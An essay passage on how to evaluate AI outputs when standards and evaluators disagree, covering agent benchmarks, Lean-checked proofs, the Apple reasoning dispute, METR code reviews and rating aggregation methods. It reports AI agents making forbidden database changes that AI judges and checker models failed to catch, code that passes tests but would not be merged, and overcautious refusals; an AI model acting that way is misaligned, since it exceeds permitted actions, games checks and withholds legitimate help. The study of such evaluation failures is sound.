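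Im ran 2,160 conversations (90 tasks, with two agent models, four safeguard settings and three repetitions) and evaluated each in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones.
- An AI judge reads the conversation, including the agent's actions, and passes or fails it.
- The same judge does this with the policy document in its prompt.
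- A simple rule checks whether the agent changed the database, and whether the task called for a change.

The benchmark fails the cancelled reservation, the judge passes it, and the simple rule reports a forbidden change.

Measurement theory separates *reliability*, whether a measure gives the same result under the same conditions, from *validity*, whether it measures what people want it to measure. The judge was reliable, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it evaluated the same conversation twice. But it was not valid by the benchmark's standard, because it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations and passed 92.3% of those that the benchmark failed.

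The benchmark might have been wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand, without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. For each conversation, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether its decision to change the database or leave it alone was right. An agent that gets proper confirmation for a request but changes the wrong item complies with the policy but fails the other two criteria.

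The final labels had 68 conversations that succeeded on the first question, 83 on the second and 67 on the third, but only 55 that succeeded on all three. The success rate in this sample is therefore anything from 46% to 69%, depending on what "success" means. (Im selected the sample partly for disagreement between evaluators, so these are not the agents' usual success rates.)

After weighting for how Im chose the sample, the benchmark's scoring matched the human labels for handling the request 82% of the time, and the judge matched them 58% of the time. Nearly all of the judge's errors were passes that should have been fails. With or without the policy in its prompt, the judge passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators confirmed a forbidden change.

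Im also tried a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. It passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it, but with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators had found entirely correct. The policy made it harsher but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. On policy compliance, none of the four original evaluators beat the 69% accuracy they would have got by calling every conversation compliant.

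The simple rule gives perfectly consistent verdicts because it checks so little. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only two of the 55 correct conversations, but it missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about the database. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but got the content or the timing wrong.

The safeguards, which had a second model check changes before the agent made them, did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In two failures that Im traced, the checking model saw only a shortened record of the conversation. One record left out the order's status and the other left out the customer's identity check, so the model rejected valid requests and would have done so even with better criteria.

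### Two annotators and one meeting

The annotators had trouble with the policy too. Working from the same document, they at first agreed about compliance on only 78 of the 120 conversations. As they had planned in advance, they met once to clarify the criterion and decided that a conversation complies if its final state does, even if the agent made a mistake and then corrected it. Each annotator then judged all 120 conversations again independently.

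| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations they agreed on | 78 (65.0%) | 89 (74.2%) |
| Agreement expected by chance, for kappa | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| Kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

The annotators agreed on 11 more conversations after the meeting, yet kappa fell slightly. The new criterion was more lenient, so both annotators called more conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Before the meeting, chance agreement was about 51 percentage points below perfect agreement, and the annotators' actual agreement was 16 points above chance. Afterwards, the gap was 37 points, and their agreement was 11 points above chance. Kappa is the points above chance divided by the gap, which is a little under a third in both cases.

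Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic, nearly doubled. It estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "compliant" verdicts. After the meeting π was about 0.76, which gives 36% instead of kappa's 63%. Unlike kappa's estimate, AC1's gets smaller as the verdicts become more one-sided. Im had planned to report both statistics, which is sensible because a team that chose between them afterwards could describe the same meeting as a failure or a success.

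The split of the disagreements can be calculated from the published figures. Before the meeting, one annotator was more lenient in 34 of the 42 disagreements. Afterwards, one was more lenient in 24 of the remaining 31. Random slips would rarely split so unevenly. The meeting settled whether corrected mistakes count, but the annotators probably still differed about something else, unless one of them kept overlooking violations.

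They also judged the same conversations both times, so the result doesn't show how well the new criterion would work on conversations they hadn't seen. To their credit, they didn't keep meeting until the number looked good. A team that keeps meeting can nearly always get a good number by loosening the criterion.

### Agreement by leaving things out

Under the new criterion, the annotators no longer had to decide how much a corrected mistake should count. That may be reasonable if the agency cares only about the database, but a customer who was first told something false might disagree. Critics of rubrics can argue more generally that people may agree only because the rubric leaves out whatever they disagreed about.

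The clearest example comes from Johnson and colleagues, whose blind and low-vision participants disagreed about whether a picture of a guide cane with red reflective tape was appropriate. Red tape often signals that the user is deafblind. The researchers left highly contested criteria out of their rubrics, so the rubric for canes doesn't mention tape. Two annotators using it could agree about every picture of a cane with red tape, and nobody who saw their results would know that the participants had disagreed. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria risks repeating dominant views.

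Something similar happened with OpenAI's Model Spec. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others offered nothing, but the judges found every response compliant. They agreed because the text gave them no reason to distinguish a helpful refusal from a useless one. In the same way, if the agency deleted the line about deadlines, Paula and Frank would agree far more often, but citizens would still miss the deadline.

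The best reply is that people leave things out whether or not they write their standard down, but others can correct a written one. Röttger and colleagues make this point about prescriptive guidelines, which readers can review and challenge. Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a rubric for a braille notetaker, and it required a screen "for visual feedback", which a blind user can't use. Anyone who uses such a device can spot that mistake in the rubric, but it would have been much harder to find if the model had only scored the pictures.

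This reply is convincing for mistakes in a rubric, but people notice a missing criterion less easily than a wrong one. A team therefore also needs to compare its rubric with something outside it. Johnson and colleagues compared theirs with the participants' majority verdicts on the workshop images, and they matched more than 80% of the time. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers wrote the rubrics from the same discussions. For the mridangam, a drum, all 16 images failed the rubric, which still matched 88% of the verdicts because the participants had also rejected nearly all of the images.

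The agency could ask Paula and Frank for an overall verdict before they fill in the form. If Frank keeps failing answers that then meet every criterion, someone can read those answers and notice that they have no deadline. The agency could also leave the question about deadlines on the form without counting it towards a pass. Paula and Frank would both record whether each answer gave the deadline, and the ministry could decide later how much that matters.

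## Public disputes about model quality, and tests both sides accept

A rubric for chatbot answers always leaves some cases to judgment. Mathematicians have a stricter standard for proofs, which is that every step must follow from the axioms and earlier results by the rules of logic. Computers can now apply that standard, so mathematicians no longer have to debate whether a proof meets it, though they still argue about many other things.

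### Checking proofs by computer

No mathematician can check every result they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, removes much of this bottleneck. Someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the logic for gaps.

Lean's kernel follows fixed rules to the letter, which makes it very different from an AI model, so using one program to check the other's work is less circular than it may seem. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

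In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean certified the proof the next day, after running several independent checkers. This is the kind of shared method Melchior had in mind, because someone who distrusts Anthropic can run the same checkers and will get the same result.

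Errors are easier to miss without such a check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, that report full or partial solutions to 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The dispute ended as soon as someone pointed out the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

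None of the three had Lean code. About 45% of the 722 papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

### Is it the right theorem?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the paper's claim.

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A person can write this in two lines of Lean and get it wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. Accidentally making the statement too easy is worse, because Lean will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

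A paper's code may also leave out its main theorem. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

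The statements of some theorems take a lot of work to read. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

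An expert who understands the formal statement may still disagree with others about whether it answers the original question. OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a precise mathematical sense. OpenAI presented this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem but didn't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

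Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem rules out this kind of existence proof unless the solver also proves further properties. He doesn't claim that the code contains an error. He and the physicists disagree about whether the theorem meets a published criterion, so experts should be able to settle the dispute by comparing the theorem with the description. Edward Witten, who helped write the description, calls the proof a very important milestone, but it could be one without meeting the criterion.

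### Is it worth having?

Mathematicians disagree much more about the value of these results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. Both could be right, since a small share of 722 papers might be enough to change a field. When OpenAI released an earlier batch in August, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he felt the importance of those problems in his bones. One of the results concerned a question he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

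They also disagree about the writing. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. The two may disagree only because they read different papers, which they could test by swapping them.

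Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The published results cover about 9% of the problems, but readers can't tell how many of the rest the model failed to solve and how many it solved in ways OpenAI found uninteresting. People who disagree about OpenAI can still accept Sutherland's argument, because anyone who wants to know how good the model is needs to see its failures too.

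People also disagree, more fundamentally, about the purpose of mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs were only ever its residue. By that standard, a correct proof that nobody can follow has achieved little so far. But the same proof is enough for someone who wants to know whether a conjecture is true, perhaps because other theorems depend on it. Both sides can accept the same Lean check, just as Paula and Frank can agree that every statement in the chatbot's answer is true.

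### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, six Apple researchers started a dispute in which it was much less clear what would count as winning. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four kinds of puzzle that can be made steadily harder. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room for longer ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

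Apple tested AI models on a puzzle in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

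This objection succeeded quickly because anyone can check the mathematics. The revised Apple paper leaves out the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that larger groups need a bigger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. It doesn't plainly say that the omitted puzzles were impossible. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, used only the Tower of Hanoi because it always has a solution.

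Shojaee and colleagues replied that their finding still held, since the models they tested mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. But in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it had little trouble with three pairs, or with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The failure with three pairs therefore seems to have been a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general.

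### Thirty-two thousand moves

The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi was harder to settle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Apple asked the models to list every move.

Lawsen argued that the models were reaching their output limits. At about 10 tokens (word fragments) per move, a 15-disk solution takes about 328,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000 or 100,000. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, although he ran only a few trials. He argued that a model that can write the program understands the puzzle.

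Lawsen's first version had a stronger argument. It assumed that models had to keep repeating the growing list of moves, which would have used up the space at around seven disks, close to where they failed. Commenters pointed out that the models didn't do this. Without the repetition, the models had room for about 12 disks, so lack of space couldn't explain why they failed at eight. Lawsen then suggested that they were choosing to stop early, and cited one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

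Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks but showed that models usually went wrong long before they ran out of space. With eight disks, they first went wrong at around move 40. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long answer, and it still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did even worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

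The exchange of arguments showed that length limits made solutions to the largest puzzles impossible to write out, but didn't cause the failures at eight disks. It left open whether those failures show a lack of reasoning.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a less dramatic explanation for failures on long, repetitive tasks. In their account, the model attends to the right parts of the text slightly imprecisely, and these small errors add up until one is large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, it simplifies to

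accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose r is 0.0001.

| Length of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

On a graph this could look like a collapse, although the model is doing the same thing at every length. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted many of the results very well, but in some cases the results deviated from it systematically, and in one it failed completely.

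*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The result shows that people can build a reliable system from models that make mistakes, but Shojaee and colleagues could still say that a single model can't solve the puzzle.

### What is left when nobody says "reasoning"

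If both sides stopped using the word "reasoning", as Chalmers recommends, they would agree that the models of early 2025 could write a correct program for a long puzzle but made mistakes when they carried out the steps themselves. They might still disagree about what this predicts. Shojaee and colleagues ask how anyone can expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably follow a sequence of steps. That was a fair question in 2025, but by November 2026 Claude had helped to write 17 million lines of code that prove the Riemann hypothesis. Newer models may be better at following steps, or following them unaided may never have mattered much for writing code.

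The rest of the dispute looks like a metalinguistic negotiation over which ability deserves to be called reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses software to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. This is a reason to ban tools if the purpose is to study what a model can do by itself, but not if it is to get integrals right.

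In *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, Dubach quotes the engineer Sean Goedecke, who objects that these puzzles test computer-like rule-following more than the kind of reasoning that mathematics requires. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* sides with Apple. It admits that many people also fail with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do tedious calculations that people get wrong. That is a good reason to expect more from a machine, but then comparing it with humans no longer helps to decide whether it reasons. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also suspect that this question may be philosophical.

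### Code that passes the tests

Programmers often write automated tests that run a piece of code and check the results. As with Lean, everyone gets the same verdict, but the tests check only the cases someone thought to include.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such tests with human judgment in its *Research Update* (2025). Its researchers took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, randomly picked one AI attempt at each, and judged whether the project could use it without substantial extra work. They looked for five kinds of problem: missing or incorrect core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other weaknesses in the code. The AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use without changes. Because the sample was only 18 tasks, METR warned readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously.

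In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 code changes written by AI for three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that takes real problems from open-source projects and checks solutions with the projects' own tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. On average, the share they accepted was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*.

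Maintainers are also inconsistent, so METR had them review changes written by humans too. If they accepted only 80% of human changes known to be good, for example, an AI that got 40% of its changes accepted would score 40 / 80 = 50%. METR's estimate that roughly half would be rejected already includes this kind of correction.

Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was poorly written, which the tests don't measure. They rejected others because the change broke other code or failed to do its main job. In those cases the maintainers were applying the same standard as the tests, which had missed an error. Better tests would remove these disagreements, but not the ones about how well the code was written.

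METR leaves open whether the agents could have written acceptable code, since they had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The study does show that a benchmark score of 60% is no reason to expect a project to accept 60% of the work. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI had also turned against the benchmark two weeks earlier, because models may have seen the problems in training and some tests were badly designed. Even people who agree to drop a test may disagree about what should replace it.

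### When experts' choices are the standard

Some kinds of work have neither a proof checker nor a set of tests. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. A choice counted as correct if it matched the experts' label. The best model matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, and the researchers estimated that humans would match them on 77%.

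A model that guessed at random would match about 46 of the 92 labels, and the best model's 60% is about 55. Luck alone would produce a score that high about one time in 25, and more often for the best of several models. So the best model may or may not be able to predict the experts' preferences better than chance.

A model could score low because it doesn't understand the proposals, or because it understands them but values different things, perhaps novelty where the experts value feasibility. The human score doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. People match the labels only 77% of the time, so some labels probably depend on who did the labelling, and a model could lose points for disagreeing where many experts would too.

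As with human raters, repeating the test would help show whether a model is mostly guessing, especially if the two proposals swap places the second time. A score far below half would be the most interesting result, because a model can't be reliably wrong without detecting what the experts prefer. With 92 pairs, the score would have to be below about 40% to show this. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it, but a score only slightly below chance wouldn't be evidence that a model detects the experts' preferences.

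To find out whether the experts or the model chose better, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results. That would be expensive, and people would still have to agree on what makes a result valuable.

### Agreeing on the test first

All these disputes were harder to settle because people chose the tests first and argued about their meaning afterwards. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to promote the idea. It usually goes roughly like this:

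1. Each side states its claim precisely enough that the other side knows what it is rejecting.
2. They look for a case in which their claims predict different results.
3. They agree on the method, often with the help of a neutral third person, and write down their predictions.
4. They run the test together, or let someone neutral run it.
5. They publish the result jointly, whatever it is, and add separate comments if they still disagree.

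An early example is *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988). Gary Latham had found that people do just as well with assigned goals as with goals they help to set, and Miriam Erez had found that they do worse. Edwin Locke, a colleague of both, mediated while they designed experiments together. Neither had made a mistake, but they found that they had assigned goals differently. Latham's experimenters had explained the goals and encouraged people to accept them, while Erez's had simply told people what to do. This accounted for most of the difference in their results.

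Kahneman took part in a similar success. He and Angus Deaton had found that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data together in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), and found that happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth.

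The method has worked less well when the parties had more at stake in a theory. In a large project on consciousness, supporters of two rival theories agreed on what each theory predicted about brain activity, and neutral laboratories tested the predictions. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory. In an earlier project on errors in judging probabilities, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig ran three experiments with Mellers as arbiter and still disagreed about what the results meant.

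People can reinterpret a result in good faith, because a test always depends on assumptions besides the claim in dispute. A prediction may fail because the theory is wrong, or because the equipment wasn't sensitive enough. Someone who reinterprets a result may even be right. In the dispute about goals, the most useful finding was a detail that neither side had thought important. The parties can make results harder to explain away by saying in advance which excuses they would accept and how much each result would change their confidence. If someone expects to be just as confident whatever happens, the test doesn't address the point in dispute.

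Lawsen and the Apple researchers could have agreed to test models on eight disks, with and without permission to write a program, and then on equally long tasks that no short program can solve. If the models failed at the same length on every task they did without a program, Lawsen would have had to give up the idea that the models were only saving space. If they did well on the long non-repetitive tasks, Apple would have had to limit its conclusion to repetitive ones. But the two sides would first have had to agree on whether using a program counts as reasoning, or leave the word "reasoning" out of their predictions.

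## Reaching a decision when the standards stay different

Even a well-designed test can't settle whether the agency should publish the chatbot's answer if Paula and Frank disagree about what the test should measure. They may argue for as long as the agency can pay them to, understand each other perfectly, and still give different verdicts. The agency then needs a way to decide without either of them changing their mind.

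Teams often combine several methods. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, built a set of test questions for AI tutors, many of which imitate students who press the tutor for an answer instead of a hint. Three groups of people checked samples of the questions:

1. Undergraduates, two per subject, judged whether each question made scientific sense and whether a real student might ask it. If they disagreed, they discussed it, and if that failed, a senior researcher decided.
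2. Doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether each question tested the risk it was meant to test. Disagreements went through the same two steps.
3. Crowd workers made a simpler version of the second judgment, in groups of three, and the majority won. All three gave different labels for 4.2% of the questions, and the senior researcher decided those.

Discussion assumes that people can persuade each other, a ruling assumes that the senior researcher knows better or has the right to decide, and a vote assumes that everyone's judgment should count equally. In one example, two workers said that a question didn't fit its risk category and one said it did. The final label was "not aligned", the same label the question would have received if all three had said it didn't fit.

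### Voting on the criteria or on the verdict

Voting can go wrong even when people share a standard. Suppose three reviewers all accept an answer only if it is both accurate and complete.

| | Accurate? | Complete? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second reviewer | yes | no | no |
| Third reviewer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The three reviewers agree that an accurate and complete answer should pass. One majority judges this answer accurate and another judges it complete, but two of the three reviewers reject it. Each reviewer is consistent, and none of them holds the combined majority view that the answer is accurate, complete and unacceptable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can happen when several judges decide a case. It differs from the problem in Arrow's theorem, which arises only when there are at least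 three options to rank.

If the reviewers treat each vote as binding on the next, the order of the votes decides the outcome.

| First vote | Second vote | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate: yes | Complete: yes | The answer passes |
| Accept: no | Accurate: yes | The answer is incomplete |
| Accept: no | Complete: yes | The answer is inaccurate |

The three majority opinions contradict one another, so the reviewers can follow only two of them. The question they decide last gets an answer that most reviewers reject. A chair who knows everyone's views can therefore choose the result by setting the order of the questions.

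Neither voting on the criteria nor voting on the verdict is always better. Suppose each of three reviewers judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority then gets a criterion right about 90% of the time. If the answer is accurate and complete, the reviewers accept it 80% of the time when they vote on the criteria, but only 70% of the time when they vote on the verdict. If it is accurate but incomplete, they reject it 91% of the time when they vote on the criteria and 93% when they vote on the verdict. Voting on the criteria therefore accepts more good answers, but also slightly more bad ones. It also shows the developers what to fix. In the example above, a vote on the verdict would reject the answer even though no majority agreed on a particular fault.

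But people can vote on criteria only if they agree on how to combine them. If Paula requires accuracy and Frank requires accuracy and completeness, they have to vote on the verdict instead. Two reviewers who disagree will tie, so the agency must bring in a third, and whoever chooses that reviewer may in effect decide the verdict.

### Averages and rulings

Unlike a vote, an average reflects how good or bad each person thinks an answer is. But it assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way and that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. If three reviewers give an answer 1 out of 5 and three give it 5, the average is 3, a score that none of them gave. Six scores of 3 produce the same average, though the agency should probably respond to the two cases very differently. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because a reviewer who gives extreme scores moves the result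 more than one who stays near the middle.

Adjudication makes the verdicts on disputed cases more consistent, but the adjudicator's blind spots then affect all of them. Greater expertise helps with disputes about facts but may not help with those about standards. A fourth psychiatrist could have ruled on the answers that divided the first three, but might only have added a fourth outlook. The ruling would need authority, such as a hospital's right to decide what its own chatbot must say.

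An AI judge isn't necessarily neutral either. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a benchmark that gave AI judges modified definitions of safety. The judges needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts to apply the new definitions faithfully, but they changed only 5% on average. If the ministry ruled that answers must include deadlines, the agency would have to check that its AI judge followed the ruling.

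### A panel with a stated make-up

When developers train a model on majority labels, the majority depends on who happened to do the labelling. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) say in *Jury Learning* that such a model represents an "aggregated pseudohuman", and propose that developers openly choose a panel instead. They used about 108,000 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time.

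1. A model learns to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would score a new comment, using their past ratings and details such as gender, race and politics.
2. A developer describes who should fill the seats on a jury, usually twelve.
3. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
4. The median of these averages is the verdict. The system also shows how often juries of the same make-up would have decided differently.

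Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed sixteen of them. The original raters were 74% white, and the moderators gave non-white people a share of jury seats 2.9 times their share of the original raters. On average, a jury's verdict differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, which tended to be ones the raters had disagreed about.

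Some of the 14% may come from the new prediction method rather than the choice of jurors. The jury model predicted ordinary raters' average scores more accurately than the standard classifier, so the two would have disagreed on some comments even if the moderators hadn't changed the mix of jurors. The researchers could separate the effects by comparing the moderators' juries with juries that the same model drew from the original mix of raters.

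The jurors are also only predictions, so there is no discussion, as there would be in a real jury. Nobody reads the comment, hears another juror's argument or gets a chance to reconsider.

For the chatbot, Paula might want more seats for benefits officials, and Frank might want more for applicants. Arguing about the panel instead of the answer is some progress, because one panel can decide many answers. But each of them can guess how officials and applicants would vote, so they may continue the same dispute by arguing about seats. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it. Their system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. They don't promise fair outcomes, and they warn that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model.

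### Reporting each criterion separately

The agency can also keep the criteria separate. Reynolds argues that a single "fail" doesn't show why a model failed, since it may have lacked the ability, refused out of excessive caution or faced an ambiguous policy. A response can also complete a task while breaking a policy, so Reynolds scores task completion and policy compliance separately.

Hazra and colleagues report 11 kinds of harm separately, which shows large changes in opposite directions that the overall average would have hidden. When they moved from single questions to longer conversations, average harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. But harm to the student's relationship with the tutor, such as excessive trust or dependence, rose from 17.7% to 77.8%, while harm from false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

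Separate scores let people with different standards use the same report. A school that worries mostly about false information could choose a different tutor from one that worries mostly about dependence. The agency has only one portal, so someone there still has to combine the scores.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Researchers also disagree about what to do with rejected verdicts. The older view is that each output has a correct label and disagreement is noise that a team should remove by voting, averaging or adjudication. *Perspectivists* treat disagreement as information about the people who gave the labels, and want to keep it.

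The older view has a good deal going for it. Raters misread, get tired and sometimes click at random, and a team that keeps every label keeps those mistakes too. Careful raters also contradict themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge pairs of AI responses in two ways, by scoring each response and by choosing the better one. People's choices matched their own scores only 60% of the time, although most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats. If lasting differences in values had caused most of the disagreement, the same pairs should have divided people both times, but the most disputed pairs in the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. (Only two people judged each pair, so some of this is bound to be chance.)

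Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that leaving out the most disputed scores, about 10% of the total, raised a weighted version of kappa from 0.48 to 0.70. Agreement always rises when researchers remove the worst disagreements, so the increase isn't evidence that the remaining labels are better. If the agency did this, it might throw out the answers without deadlines that it needs to decide about.

The other argument for a single label is that a product has to do one thing. The chatbot either mentions the deadline or doesn't, and a filter either removes a comment or leaves it up. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) concede that this is a problem for perspectivists. Models usually produce one output, and researchers have few ways to evaluate it besides comparing it with the majority's label.

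Perspectivists can reply that people can make one decision without pretending to share an opinion. Fleisig and colleagues point out that "bias" can mean statistical deviation or prejudice, and that a rater whose scores are far from the average needn't be prejudiced. The rater may belong to the group that a comment insults and understand the comment better than the other raters do, in which case the average may reflect prejudice. An average can also correspond to a view that nobody holds, like the 3 that came from scores of 1 and 5.

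People disagree about more than matters of taste. Fleisig and colleagues mention a study in which people disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". In another, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it had the features the code banned, perhaps because they were thinking about the person who would get into trouble. Raters can disagree in the same way when they have different consequences in mind.

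Perspectivists still need to separate unusual opinions from careless work. One method is to include items on which no reasonable person could disagree and check who gets those wrong. Researchers also can't assume that a rater's demographic group explains their opinion. In one study of hate speech that Fleisig and colleagues cite, race helped to predict disagreement and social media use helped a great deal, but gender and education didn't help.

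Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, take a position between the two. When people count how often a name appears in a document, a disagreement means someone miscounted. But identifying sexist language requires people to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so some of their disagreement is worth keeping. Kraus and Kroll warn against forcing agreement on tasks of the second kind. They describe a study of television violence in which the raters agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

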